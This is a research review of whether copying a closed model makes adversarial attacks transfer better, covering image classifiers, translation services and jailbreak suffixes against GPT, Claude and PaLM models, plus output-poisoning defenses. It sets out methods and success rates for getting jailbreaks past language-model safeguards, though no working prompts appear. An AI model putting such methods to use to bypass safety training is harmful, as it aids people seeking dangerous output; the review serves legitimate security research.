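Jagielski and colleagues made very close copies of small image classifiers by calculating their weights directly instead of relying on training alone. The networks had a single hidden layer, whose units each switch on or off at certain inputs. The researchers located those inputs, compared the slope of the output on either side, and used the difference to calculate each unit's weights. They then used ordinary training to correct the remaining numerical errors. For networks of 50,000 to 400,000 parameters, every attack computed on the copy also worked on the target, even though the largest copies agreed with their targets on only 99.31% of test images.

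This method needs the target's raw scores to 64-bit precision and between about 600,000 and 5 million queries, and it does not extend to deeper networks. It shows that transfer reaches 100% when the copy computes almost the same function as the target everywhere. This result has little bearing on someone who trains a copy of a large model from its answers.

Trained copies can fall well short of this even when the copier has every advantage. In another experiment, Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained networks on the same images of clothing, labeled by the same target. The models agreed on 93.4% of ordinary test images but on only 67.1% of images altered to fool the target. When the researchers also fixed the starting weights and the order of the data, leaving only small variations in the computer's arithmetic, agreement on the altered images rose to just 73.6%.

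### Surrogates that never saw the target's answers

None of these experiments includes a baseline surrogate trained without the target's answers, but Demontis and colleagues tested such surrogates. They trained target classifiers on 5,900 images to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, then trained surrogates on 5,900 different images with the correct labels, without querying the targets. They repeated this ten times with several kinds of classifier, each in a simpler and a more complex version of similar accuracy.

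When the gradients of the surrogate and the target were more closely aligned (had a higher cosine), the two models produced more similar alterations, and attacks computed on the surrogate came closer to doing as much damage as attacks computed on the target itself. Simpler surrogates usually transferred better, because their loss varied more smoothly and depended less on which images they were trained on. They did about as well with only 20% of the training images. A second experiment, on software that detects malicious Android apps, gave broadly the same results.

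For imitation defenses, these results mean that an attacker who can collect data like the target's may already have a well-aligned surrogate. They also suggest that Papernot and colleagues' most striking figures are weak evidence of how much imitation helps. After only 800 queries, the best copies led digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google to mislabel 96.19% and 88.94% of altered images. But the researchers had trained both classifiers themselves on a public collection of digits, and the comparison includes no surrogate trained on that collection alone.

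Commercial services that recognize ordinary photographs are harder to attack. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) tested 180 combinations of attack components against object recognition and gender classification on four leading platforms. The attacks performed poorly on average, but some designs succeeded consistently, including a simple one-step gradient method against object recognition. Only some conclusions from laboratory studies carried over to the platforms. The platforms often return several labels for one image, and these may not match the surrogate's labels, so the study had to extend the usual measures of success.

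Even when the average is low, a few attacks may also be as strong as the best that Sitawarin and colleagues found. The attacker still has to pick the right surrogate, and knowing how the target was trained can help.

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) examined that clue in *RobustBlack* using ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Many owners make their classifiers more robust, or harder to fool, by training them on altered images with correct labels. The researchers ran attacks from ordinary and robust surrogates, limiting changes to 4/255 of the brightness range. Most attacks relied on transfer alone, but a few also used the target's answers to refine the attack.

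Attacks from ordinary surrogates succeeded more often than attacks from robust ones against an ordinary target, by an average of 35.19 percentage points, but less often against robust targets, by an average of about 6.4 points. For example, using a robust surrogate raised one attack's success rate against a highly robust network from 0.53% to 8.16%, and another's from 1.26% to 12.55%. Most attacks on the strongest targets still failed. Measured by cosine similarity on 1,000 images, the gradients of robust targets were better aligned with those of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures were very different.

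Djilani and colleagues note that *BlackboxBench* (Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 59 attacks, also found that attacks transfer better between models trained in compatible ways. An attacker can benefit from this without a copy of the target. It may be enough to work out whether the target is robust and then pick a suitable public model, which takes much less information than imitating the target.

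A surrogate can also match only part of the target. One of the robust targets combined a robust network with an ordinary one. It ranked second in robustness to attacks that used its own gradients, but several transfer attacks succeeded more often against it than against lower-ranked targets. Djilani and colleagues think the ordinary network made it vulnerable, because the attackers' surrogates were also ordinary.

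### Imitated translation services

*Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* includes a comparison, on a commercial system, between a copy and a surrogate that never used the system's answers. Most of the image studies lack such a comparison. Wallace, Stern and Song copied Google's, Bing's and Systran's English-to-German systems, using about 4.5 million sentences for each. They estimated that the data for a copy could cost as little as $10.

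The researchers judged the copies with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a reference. On news text, each copy scored within 0.6 points of the service it imitated. They also measured fidelity by scoring each copy's translations against the service's own.

The researchers then used the copies' gradients to choose which words or word fragments of an input to replace. In one attack, they tried to change a chosen word in the translation to its opposite. In another, they turned a sentence into nonsense that the copy still translated as if it were the original. This method could produce offensive or threatening output from gibberish. They tried both attacks on 200 sentences.

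| | Google | Bing | Systran |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU of the service on news text | 32.0 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| BLEU of its copy on the same text | 31.5 | 32.4 | 27.6 |
| Similarity of the copy's translations to the service's (BLEU) | 65.6 | 67.7 | 69.0 |
| Transfer rate, flipped words | 22.0% | 12.0% | 23.0% |
| Transfer rate, nonsense inputs | 17.5% | 14.5% | 11.0% |

Between 77% and 91% of the attacks worked on the copies, and between 11% and 23% of those also worked on the services. Attacks didn't transfer better from more faithful copies. Nonsense inputs transferred least to Systran, which had the most faithful copy, and most to Google, which had the least faithful one. Three systems are too few to establish a trend, and some services may be easier to mislead than others.

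Attacks made against a model that Wallace, Stern and Song trained on public translations transferred to Google 8.8% of the time. They don't say which type of attack this figure covers, so imitation raised the transfer rate by either 8.7 percentage points, if it covers nonsense inputs, or 13.2 points, if it covers flipped words. If the baseline test used about as many attacks as the other tests, the smaller gain is roughly two and a half standard errors from zero. This is reasonable evidence that copying helped, but the estimate is imprecise and comes from one copy and one baseline model. A similar comparison, from their test of a defense on a target they trained themselves, showed a larger gain, with 38% of attacks transferring against a rough baseline of 11.5%.

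They also searched for phrases that would work when added to any sentence, the closest counterpart in translation to a jailbreak suffix. One such phrase made Bing drop both the phrase and whatever followed it in 76 of 100 test inputs. Another made Systran's translations almost unrelated to its original ones, with a similarity of 5.46 BLEU. Random additions of the same length left the similarity at about 60, so the effect did not come from length alone. They did not compute comparable phrases on the model trained on public translations, so it is unclear how much of this success depended on imitation.

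### When a less faithful surrogate does better

A given attack may work better when computed on another model than on a perfect copy of the target, even though the perfect copy contains everything an attacker could want to know about the target. Papernot and colleagues found such a case when they trained a digit classifier to resist small alterations. With larger alterations, a one-step attack fooled the classifier 10.12% of the time when computed on its own gradients and 38.54% of the time when computed on an imperfect copy.

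They attribute this to the training, which flattened the target's loss around ordinary images so that its gradient no longer pointed toward nearby mistakes, though the mistakes remained. The copy had learned only from labels, so it did not inherit the flat regions. A perfect replica would have inherited them and made a worse surrogate for this attack. The copy's advantage mostly disappeared when the researchers trained the target on larger alterations. In one comparison, attacks built from the target's own gradients then fooled it 29.56% of the time, compared with 10.30% for attacks built from the copy's gradients.

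An attacker with a perfect replica could get around this problem by computing candidates on a smoother model and using the replica to check which ones work. The replica would predict every outcome correctly without supplying a useful gradient. In the linear example too, the surrogate with the wrong constant gave the right direction but not the right stopping point.

Smoothness probably also explains why a slightly robust surrogate can help. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon argued in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) that such surrogates improve attacks aimed at a particular wrong label. Djilani and colleagues report that Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied models trained on mildly altered images and confirmed that smoothness and similar gradients matter. The 35-point disadvantage of robust surrogates against an ordinary target is consistent with these findings, because Djilani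 and colleagues used much more robust models. Together, the results suggest that transfer to an ordinary target first improves and then declines as the surrogate becomes more robust, although the studies used different attacks and nobody has measured the full range in one experiment.

The relationship between transfer and output agreement also varies. Among copies made in the same way, attacks built on the more accurate ones tended to transfer better, as with Papernot and colleagues' nine architectures. But when copies are trained on different kinds of queries, attacks from the less accurate ones can transfer better, as they did on traffic signs. If the attacker can change the input a lot and any mistake will do, attacks from a crude copy transfer at close to the maximum rate, and a closer copy adds little. If only a small change is allowed or the attacker needs a particular mistake, transfer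 can remain low until the copy's gradients closely match the target's.

An imitation defense can therefore reduce a copy's agreement with the target without reducing transfer, for instance by corrupting only the answers that determine the constant in the linear example. A defense that hid how the target responds to inputs just outside the ordinary data could also make attacks fail more often, while the copy still labeled ordinary images almost as well as it would without the defense.

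## Does the same hold for jailbreaks of language models?

Zou and colleagues found the first evidence about language models by chance, while testing their suffixes on commercial chatbots. They chose Vicuna as a surrogate largely for simplicity, but it had been trained on ChatGPT's answers, so their tests compared one target that the surrogate had imitated with several that it had not.

### Suffixes computed on Vicuna

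The researchers tried their suffixes with 388 harmful requests on five commercial models, including GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model tried to answer. In the last row, a request counts if any of several suffixes worked.

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
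| With a suffix from Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| With a suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of several suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The gap between GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 in the last row is very large, and Zou and colleagues suggested imitation as a reason. Earlier research on image models had found that attacks transfer more easily between a model and its distilled copy than between independent models. Zou and colleagues added that GPT-4 and Claude 2 might look safer than GPT-3.5 only because Vicuna was not a copy of either.

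The rest of the table fits this explanation less well. Suffixes from Vicuna alone worked as often on GPT-4 as on GPT-3.5, although the researchers describe Vicuna's training data as GPT-3.5's answers. GPT-4 answered more of the requests without a suffix, so adding one raised its rate by 26.5 percentage points, compared with 32.5 for GPT-3.5, but this difference is still small. The two models may share weaknesses because they have the same developer.

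The results don't show whether PaLM-2, a Google model, resisted the suffix better than GPT-3.5, the model Vicuna had imitated. The attack's measured success rate was almost as high on PaLM-2, but the researchers checked eight of its replies to each request and only one of GPT-3.5's. If every reply had the same independent chance of success, PaLM-2's rate of 31.7% over eight replies would mean 4.7% for a single reply. Requests differ in how easily they get through, so the real single-reply rate is somewhere between 4.7% and 31.7%, which is too wide a range to tell which model was more resistant.

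Claude 1 is the hardest case for the imitation explanation. Success against it rose from 2.6% to 37.6% when the researchers computed the suffix on Guanaco, another public model, as well as on Vicuna. Neither surrogate had been trained on Claude's answers. The increase closed most of the gap with GPT-3.5, either because the mix of public models changed or because the search happened to find a better suffix. Each figure comes from only one or two suffixes, so luck is a serious possibility.

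Almost none of the attacks worked on Claude 2. Zou and colleagues noticed that its chat website seemed to screen requests with a separate filter before they reached the model, while the API did not. A filter or better refusal training would lower the success rate regardless of which surrogate an attacker used.

In another experiment, they computed suffixes on several surrogates and averaged how well each surrogate's suffixes worked across a set of closed models. Llama models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs gave the best average. This shows that training on a strong model's answers can produce a better surrogate, but the average doesn't show whether the suffixes worked especially well on Claude.

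Zou and colleagues proposed testing this by distilling copies of Claude and GPT-4, as Vicuna's developers had done with ChatGPT, and checking whether the attack then worked better. Their figures are for models from 2023. They warned the companies before publishing and expected their examples to stop working, so the table is now useful only as evidence about why suffixes transfer.

### Training a surrogate on harmless answers

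Angell and colleagues later ran something close to the proposed test, with open models standing in for closed ones. They first measured how transfer varied among 20 existing Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They put each of 313 harmful requests into 33 jailbreak forms, making 10,329 inputs, and collected ten replies to every input from every model. They rated these two million replies with Souly and colleagues' scorer.

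To measure how similar two models are, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded each model's internal representation of each instruction, about four-fifths of the way through its layers. For every instruction they then found the 100 others whose representations lay closest to it. Two models count as similar if they tend to pick the same neighbors. If $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the sets of all the neighbor links in the two models, the similarity is

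$$m = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|} = \frac{s}{200 - s}$$

where *s* is the average number of neighbors, out of 100, that an instruction has in common in both models. Two unrelated models would share about one neighbor by chance, which gives a similarity of 0.005. Because the measure depends only on which instructions lie near each other, it can compare models of different sizes.

They compared this with how well a jailbreak's strength on a source model predicted its success on a target model. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen input that jailbroke the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen input that did not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. Highly similar models never had a low score, but some dissimilar models also had high scores, so similarity seems to be sufficient but not necessary for transfer. The relationship was stronger among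 models with at least 14 billion parameters.

The 380 pairs in this analysis amount to 190 distinct comparisons among the same 20 models, because the count includes each pair in both directions and the researchers averaged the two. Similar models often have the same developer, training data and safety methods, any of which could give them common weaknesses. The researchers also chose the layer that predicted transfer best, which probably makes the relationship look stronger than it would on new models.

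They therefore tried to change the similarity themselves. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate that same Qwen model, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Each surrogate was trained for one pass on its target's answers to the 52,000 harmless instructions and on 5,120 of its own refusals.

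In the pair with Gemma, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. By the formula above, the two models went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbors to about 59. In the other pairs, similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Most of the rise came early in training, which suggests that an attacker could get much of the benefit with far fewer queries.

Transfer also improved. The researchers first took the existing jailbreaks that were strong on the surrogate and averaged their best scores on the target. This average rose during training in all three pairs, whatever threshold they used for a strong jailbreak. They then used gradients to compute new suffixes on each surrogate before and after training, and the suffixes from the trained surrogates transferred better in every pair.

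This is the most direct evidence that imitation makes jailbreaks transfer better, and it is stronger than the Vicuna result because the researchers changed the surrogate themselves. But every trained surrogate learned from the model it was later used to attack. Without one trained on another model's answers, the experiment cannot separate the effect of copying the target from that of extra training on good answers.

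Their choice of comparisons may also have exaggerated the improvement. For the new suffixes, they compared the original surrogate with the best version saved during training, which gave the trained model several chances to do well. For the existing jailbreaks, training could change which ones passed the threshold. If a surrogate became harder to jailbreak, only inputs that are strong against most models would still pass, and their average success on the target would rise even if the surrogate had not become more like the target.

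Angell and colleagues conclude that greater similarity caused the better transfer. But similarity and transfer did not rise in step. They think this is because they measured similarity at a single layer, while transfer depends on the whole model. That may be right, but the mismatch could also mean that training improved transfer in some other way.

Distillation barely changed the similarity between an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. Developers often distill their small models from larger ones or train both on the same data, so these two were already about as similar as this method could make them. The researchers didn't report how well jailbreaks transferred between the two. If distillation also barely changes transfer, an attacker who can download a close relative of the closed model gains little by copying it, and preventing imitation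 would do little to stop that attacker.

### Copies of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude

In *LoFT*, Shah, Sharma and colleagues (2023) attacked three real closed models. They reasoned that a surrogate only needs to imitate the target near the harmful request, because the search for a suffix stays close to that request. A surrogate that matches the target there should give more useful gradients. They collected each closed model's answers to requests that resembled harmful ones, discarded the refusals, and fine-tuned two Vicuna models on the rest. They then computed suffixes on the fine-tuned models and tried them on all three targets.

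Each cell below gives two scores for the replies. The first is the percentage that contained no refusal phrase. For the second, people judged whether each reply was relevant to the request and actually harmful.

| Extra training of the surrogate | On Claude | On GPT-3.5 | On GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 / 0.0 | 48.7 / 4.9 | 36.9 / 1.3 |
| Claude's answers | 0.5 / 0.0 | 67.9 / 43.6 | 18.7 / 8.7 |
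| GPT-3.5's answers | 0.0 / 0.0 | 52.8 / 14.6 | 5.1 / 2.8 |
| GPT-4's answers | 0.0 / 0.5 | 5.1 / 3.4 | 89.7 / 1.0 |

The paper's summary reports gains of 39, 7 and 0.5 percentage points in harmful answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude. In all three cases, the gain came from a surrogate trained on a different model's answers. Harmful answers from GPT-3.5 rose from 4.9% to 43.6% with the surrogate that had learned from Claude, but only to 14.6% with the one that had learned from GPT-3.5 itself. The copy of GPT-4 did no better against GPT-4 than a surrogate with no extra training. (The gain against Claude amounts to about two replies, which human judges considered harmful although the phrase list had marked them as refusals.)

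Whether imitating the target seems to help depends on the score used. Averaged over the three targets, 47.7% of replies avoided a refusal phrase when the surrogate had learned from the target, compared with 16.1% when it had learned from another model. The averages for harmful answers show the opposite pattern, at 5.2% and 9.8% respectively.

Most of the first difference comes from a single result. GPT-4 responded without refusing in 89.7% of cases when the suffix came from the copy of GPT-4, but only about 1% of the answers were harmful. Shah and colleagues found that the suffix contained the word "football" and that GPT-4 mostly wrote about football, whatever the request was.

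They attribute Claude's success as a teacher to the quality of the training data. Claude's variations on the harmful requests stayed closer to the originals in wording than the GPT models' did, so its surrogate may have learned more about the relevant inputs. This could be true, but it differs from the idea they set out to test. Better coverage of harmful requests might improve a surrogate against any target, whereas they originally argued that the surrogate should resemble one particular target. The data don't fully fit the new explanation either. GPT-4's variations were slightly closer to the originals than GPT-3.5's on two of three measures, but the surrogate trained on GPT-4's answers was much worse against GPT-3.5.

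The benefit of the extra training again depends on the baseline. The 4.9% figure comes from suffixes computed on two Vicuna models. In an earlier trial, the researchers used two Vicuna and two Guanaco models without extra training, and 20.8% of the attacks on GPT-3.5 succeeded, more than the 14.6% from the surrogates trained on GPT-3.5's own answers. Training the four models on Claude's answers raised their success rate to 35.6%, a gain of about 15 points instead of 39. An attacker who chose better public models would therefore have gained much less from the extra training, and nothing from copying GPT-3.5.

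### Imitation or weaker refusals

Fine-tuning may also have produced these gains by changing how the surrogates refuse. Shah and colleagues removed refusals from the training data, so fine-tuning trained their surrogates to answer requests close to harmful ones. Training on answers from any model that responds to such requests could have this effect, which would explain why a surrogate trained on Claude's answers worked so well against GPT-3.5.

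It is less obvious why weaker refusals should make a suffix transfer better. A surrogate that never refuses is poorly suited to the search, but partly weakened refusals might help. They may let the search find a suffix that keeps the subject of the request unchanged, rather than one that avoids a firm refusal by changing the subject.

Some of the results on GPT-3.5 fit this account. Further training the surrogate on Claude's answers raised the share of replies without a refusal phrase from 48.7% to 67.9%. Among those replies, the share that were harmful rose much more, from about 10% to about 64%. Most of the improvement therefore came from GPT-3.5 answering the actual request more often rather than refusing less often.

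Removing refusals can't explain everything, though. The training data from GPT-4 contained no refusals either, yet the resulting surrogate didn't increase harmful answers from the GPT models. Angell and colleagues also saw better transfer even though their training data included refusals. Those refusals were responses to plainly harmful requests, so the surrogates may still have become more willing to answer the same requests in jailbreak form.

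Neither study includes a surrogate whose refusals the researchers weakened without using a closed model's answers. If such a surrogate worked as well as the copies, hiding or altering a closed model's answers would not protect that model, because an attacker can weaken a public model's refusals with data from other sources.

### What else predicts transfer

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked inside the models for signs that a suffix would carry over. Earlier research had found that refusing depends largely on one direction in a model's internal representations. To find that direction, they averaged these representations, *a*, over harmful requests, averaged them again over harmless requests, and subtracted:

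$$v = \overline{a}_{\text{harmful}} - \overline{a}_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \text{push} = a(x)\cdot v \;-\; a(x, s)\cdot v$$

Here *x* is a request and *s* is a suffix. The push is how far the suffix moves the model's representation away from refusal.

The researchers computed 10,000 suffixes on each of four open models and tested each suffix on 99 requests other than the one it was made for. In every model, attacks with a larger push succeeded more often. An increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplied the odds of success by between 3.6 and 35, depending on the model. Similarity between the original and tested requests had a much smaller effect and less than doubled the odds in every model.

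These results concern transfer from one request to another on the same model. Ball and colleagues tested transfer between only one pair of models. Suffixes computed on a small Llama 3.2 model, which resists jailbreaks relatively well, worked on a Qwen model more often than suffixes from Qwen worked on Llama. The push again predicted success on Qwen, but too few attacks succeeded on Llama to show any pattern.

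Similarity alone cannot explain why attacks transfer more easily in one direction than the other, because the similarity between two models is the same in both directions. Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions, so they could not detect this imbalance. If it is common, an attacker may do better with a public surrogate that is hard to jailbreak than with one that resembles the target.

Measuring the push is also close to measuring success, because a model that is about to comply has usually moved away from refusal internally. Ball and colleagues therefore changed the search on Llama 3.2 to favor suffixes with a larger push. The success rate across 20 requests rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at best, and fell to about 1% when they favored the push too heavily. The push seems to have a real effect, though a small one in this test.

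It is unclear whether training a surrogate to imitate the target moves its refusal direction closer to the target's. Harmless answers contain no refusals, so training on them could do this only indirectly, by making the two models represent text in similar ways. None of the studies above that trained surrogates compared the two models' refusal directions before and after training.

A suffix can also fail to transfer because it fits the surrogate too closely. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much each part of an input influenced a model by removing the parts one at a time. In one example, a suffix computed on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters accounted for 63% of the influence on that model but only 35% on the 13-billion-parameter version, which refused the request. Swapping the two halves of the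 suffix lowered its influence on the original model to 40%, so its effect depended on the exact order of its tokens. Zou and colleagues had seen signs of the same problem when success against closed models rose and then fell as their search continued, although the suffix kept working on the surrogates.

Lin and colleagues then tried suffixes from the 7-billion-parameter model on several targets, measuring success by a count of refusal phrases. The suffixes succeeded on only 1.4% of requests with the larger model in the same family, but on 92.3% with Vicuna and 96.1% with Mixtral, an open model from a different developer. If closeness to the surrogate mattered most, the larger model should have been among the easiest targets. Vicuna and Mixtral seem to have been easier to jailbreak in general.

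In the calculation for image classifiers, too, the damage from an attack depended on the target's sensitivity as well as on gradient alignment. Comparing one surrogate's success on several targets mostly measures how sensitive those targets are. The table that made GPT-3.5 look so vulnerable to Vicuna's suffixes was a comparison of this kind. To learn whether a closer surrogate helps, researchers have to hold the target fixed and change the surrogate.

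With the suffixes in Lin and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 also responded to 27.2% of requests without a refusal phrase, and o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, did so for 43.3%. But the average harmfulness scores were only 1.80 and 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 5, so many of these apparent successes probably gave the attacker little help.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested suffixes on 13 open models and found that they transferred inconsistently. Models trained by preference optimization, which teaches a model to favor replies that people rate more highly, were very hard to jailbreak, while models trained only on example answers were much easier. The paper's 2025 version extends the finding of failed transfer to other recent attacks.

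In the preference-trained models, suffixes often failed even when the researchers computed them directly on the target. Even a perfect copy would not help an attacker in those cases, so preventing imitation would make no difference. How often this happens is less clear, because Zou and colleagues had reported that one suffix computed directly on Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose training included preference optimization, worked on 84% of new requests. The results may differ partly because of how thoroughly each team searched and how it judged the replies.

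*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* found that a suffix computed on one model for one request can work on other requests and other models with little special preparation. If attackers can compute many such suffixes and keep the best, they raise the baseline success rate without imitating the closed model.

### Jailbreaks hidden in images

Some models accept images as well as text, and attackers can optimize an image on a surrogate much as they would a suffix. The search should be easier than it is for text. But the images that Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025) optimized in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* rarely worked on other models.

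Only two kinds of pairs showed even partial transfer: models with the same pretraining and starting weights but slightly different training data for images and text, and versions of a single model saved at different points in training. Schaeffer and colleagues considerably improved transfer to a particular target by computing the image on a larger group of models, all very similar to that target.

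Taken alone, these results suggest that imitation is useful to an attacker but difficult. A very close surrogate helped, but the partial successes involved models with almost the same training history, which an attacker cannot reproduce by collecting answers. Chang and colleagues' study of fixed jailbreak prompts also found the closest agreement between models from the same pretraining run. Preventing imitation would weaken these attacks only if copying could make a surrogate similar enough to the target without that shared history.

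More recent findings differ on how closely the surrogate must match the target. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) reports that images computed on open models can get past the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed Google model, even when the attacker has only a rough approximation of when systems refuse. If so, attackers don't need a faithful copy for this kind of attack either.

Sometimes an attacker already has a model closely related to the target. Many companies build a private model by fine-tuning a public one, and *One Leak Away* (2025) studied jailbreaks that transfer from a pretrained model to its fine-tuned versions. Using several fine-tuned surrogates improved transfer moderately, but each extra one added less than the last, and a small, varied set was enough to find the features that mattered. If the owner of such a private model altered its answers, the public model would remain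 just as useful to an attacker.

### A cleaner experiment

A better test would start from one public model and make several surrogates that differ only in their extra training. The first would get none, the second would learn from the target's answers, and the third would learn from a different model's answers to the same prompts. A fourth would train on its own answers, to show the effect of further training by itself. The test would also need to include the best available public surrogate for comparison.

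Using two targets, A and B, would separate the effect of copying a particular model from the effect of learning from a good teacher. Let $T_{XY}$ be the attack success rate on target *Y* with suffixes from a surrogate trained on *X*'s answers. The benefit of learning from the right model is then

$$S = \frac{(T_{AA} - T_{BA}) + (T_{BB} - T_{AB})}{2}$$

If A is easy to jailbreak, both rates in the first bracket rise and their difference stays about the same. If A's answers make a better surrogate in general, $T_{AA}$ and $T_{AB}$ both rise, and the two changes cancel.

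In the human ratings from Shah and colleagues, the benefit is 4.7 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but −14.5 points for GPT-3.5 and Claude. One odd suffix can decide a whole row of the table, so results this erratic are hard to interpret. The experiment would therefore need many independently computed suffixes from each surrogate. If the success rates of suffixes from the same surrogate had a standard deviation of 20 points, a researcher would need about 63 suffixes from each of two surrogates to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between them. Testing one suffix on hundreds of requests would not solve the problem, because all the results would still depend on that suffix.

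Each suffix would also need several replies per request, because Angell and colleagues found that for nearly one in five inputs, the scores of the ten replies ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. Having people rate at least some of the replies would guard against another case like the one about football.

To control for refusals, the researcher could train two versions of each surrogate, one that kept its refusals and one that had lost some of them. Within each version, surrogates trained on different teachers would have to refuse equally often, on both jailbreak prompts and bare requests. If training on the right teacher helped only when refusals had weakened unequally, imitation would not be the cause. If it helped at every level of refusal, that would be good evidence that the surrogate had learned something specific to the target.

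*TransferBreaker* (2026), a study of speech recognition, varied the surrogate's closeness to the target step by step. It attacked fine-tuned speech-to-text systems and measured the percentage of words they got wrong. Attacks computed on the public model from which the target was fine-tuned produced error rates of 21.7% to 32.7% across four tests. When the surrogate was fine-tuned by the target's procedure on different data, the rates were 40.7% to 48.9%. Using the target's own training data as well added only about 4.5 points in each test. Most of the improvement came from knowing how the owner had trained the system, and none of these surrogates learned from the target's answers.

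In a similar experiment with jailbreaks, a researcher could train surrogates on 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 of the target's answers and see where transfer stops improving. It would be best to start with an open target, because the researcher could directly measure gradient alignment and how well the attack works on the target's own weights. The researcher could then repeat the main comparisons on a closed model. A surrogate trained on deliberately altered answers would show how much of any gain from imitation a defense can remove.

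## Altering or withholding outputs

The owner of a closed model can hinder copying by withholding part of each answer, or by changing the answers in ways that honest users barely notice but that harm a model trained on them. Researchers developed most of these methods on image classifiers, whose full answer is a probability for each class. They usually judged a method by how accurate the copy was and how much less useful it made the answers to honest users.

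### Returning less

The simplest method is to return only the most likely label. Honest users lose the probabilities, but the labels are as accurate as before. *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) tested this against a copier who sent 50,000 ordinary photographs. Withholding the probabilities lowered the copy's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points when the target had ten classes, but by 23.4 points when it classified 200 bird species. The larger loss is probably because the probabilities also show which species the target tends to confuse, and that information is more useful when there are many classes.

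Withholding probabilities also made attacks transfer less often in the experiments by Juuti and colleagues and by He and colleagues.

Some companies returned only the highest probabilities. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, calculated that OpenAI's interface at the time gave 2% of the available values and AI21 Studio's gave 0.03%. They objected that withholding the rest deprives honest users of useful information and makes it harder for outsiders to examine the models.

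Another option is to return every probability but distort them without changing which label ranks first. *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (2018) does this with an extra layer at the end of the classifier, which shifts the probabilities in a way meant to increase the copy's errors. But a copier can ignore the probabilities and train on the top labels, which the distortion doesn't change, and the defense then protects no better than returning labels alone. When Orekondy and colleagues trained a copy this way on ten classes of photographs, it recovered up to its full original accuracy. Kariyappa and Qureshi also found that the distortion gave only marginal protection.

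### Prediction poisoning

To do more, an owner must sometimes return a wrong label. Orekondy and colleagues choose the wrong answers by working out how each one would affect the copy's training. A copier trains by repeatedly adjusting the copy's weights to bring its answers closer to the target's. Let *G* be a matrix with one row for each class, where each row is the direction in which the weights must move to make the copy favor that class. If the target returns the probabilities *y*, the training step points along $G^{\mathsf T}y$, the average of the rows weighted by *y*. An altered answer $\tilde y$ produces a step along $G^{\mathsf T}\tilde y$ instead. Prediction poisoning picks the answer that turns the step furthest from its proper direction:

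$$\max_{\tilde y}\;\left\lVert \frac{G^{\mathsf T}\tilde y}{\lVert G^{\mathsf T}\tilde y\rVert}-\frac{G^{\mathsf T}y}{\lVert G^{\mathsf T}y\rVert}\right\rVert^2 = \max_{\tilde y}\; 2\,(1-\cos\phi) \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_k|\tilde y_k-y_k|\le\varepsilon$$

Here $\phi$ is the angle between the two steps, and $\varepsilon$ limits the total change to the probabilities, which can never exceed 2.

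The owner cannot see the copy, so the method calculates *G* on a stand-in network with fixed random weights. For each class, it calculates the training step that would follow from putting all the probability on that class, and it keeps the class that gives the largest angle. It then mixes the answer that puts all the probability on that class with the true answer until the total change reaches $\varepsilon$.

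On handwritten digits, the defense reduced the strongest copy's accuracy from 99.1% to 69.8%, while the target's accuracy fell by less than 1 percentage point. The accuracy of a copy made with artificial queries fell from 87.3% to 35.7%, with the same loss to the target. On birds, the copy's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9%, and the target's fell by 2 percentage points.

The defense changes the direction of the copy's training steps less than these figures might suggest. In a test on ten classes of photographs, the researchers gave the defense the copy's exact weights. When the alterations kept the target within 10% of its normal accuracy, they turned the training step by an average of 24.9 degrees. The cosine of that angle is about 0.91, so a short step of the same length would still make about 91% of the usual progress on that example. The average step pointed the wrong way only when the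 defense could replace the whole answer.

### Misleading only suspicious queries

Prediction poisoning alters everyone's answers. Adaptive misinformation, the method that Kariyappa and Qureshi proposed, alters only the answers to queries that look unlike the target's training data. The target tends to be less confident about such inputs, so the method uses its highest probability, $y_{\max}$, to decide. It mixes the target's answer $f(x)$ with the answer $\hat f(x)$ of a second model, which the owner has trained to be wrong:

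$$y' = (1-\alpha)\,f(x)+\alpha\,\hat f(x), \qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,\nu(y_{\max}-\tau)}}$$

The owner sets the threshold $\tau$. Kariyappa and Qureshi used $\nu = 1000$, so the false answer's weight falls from nearly 100% to less than 0.01% as the target's confidence rises from 0.01 below the threshold to 0.01 above it. Raising the threshold catches more copiers but also gives false answers to more honest users, particularly those who submit unusual images.

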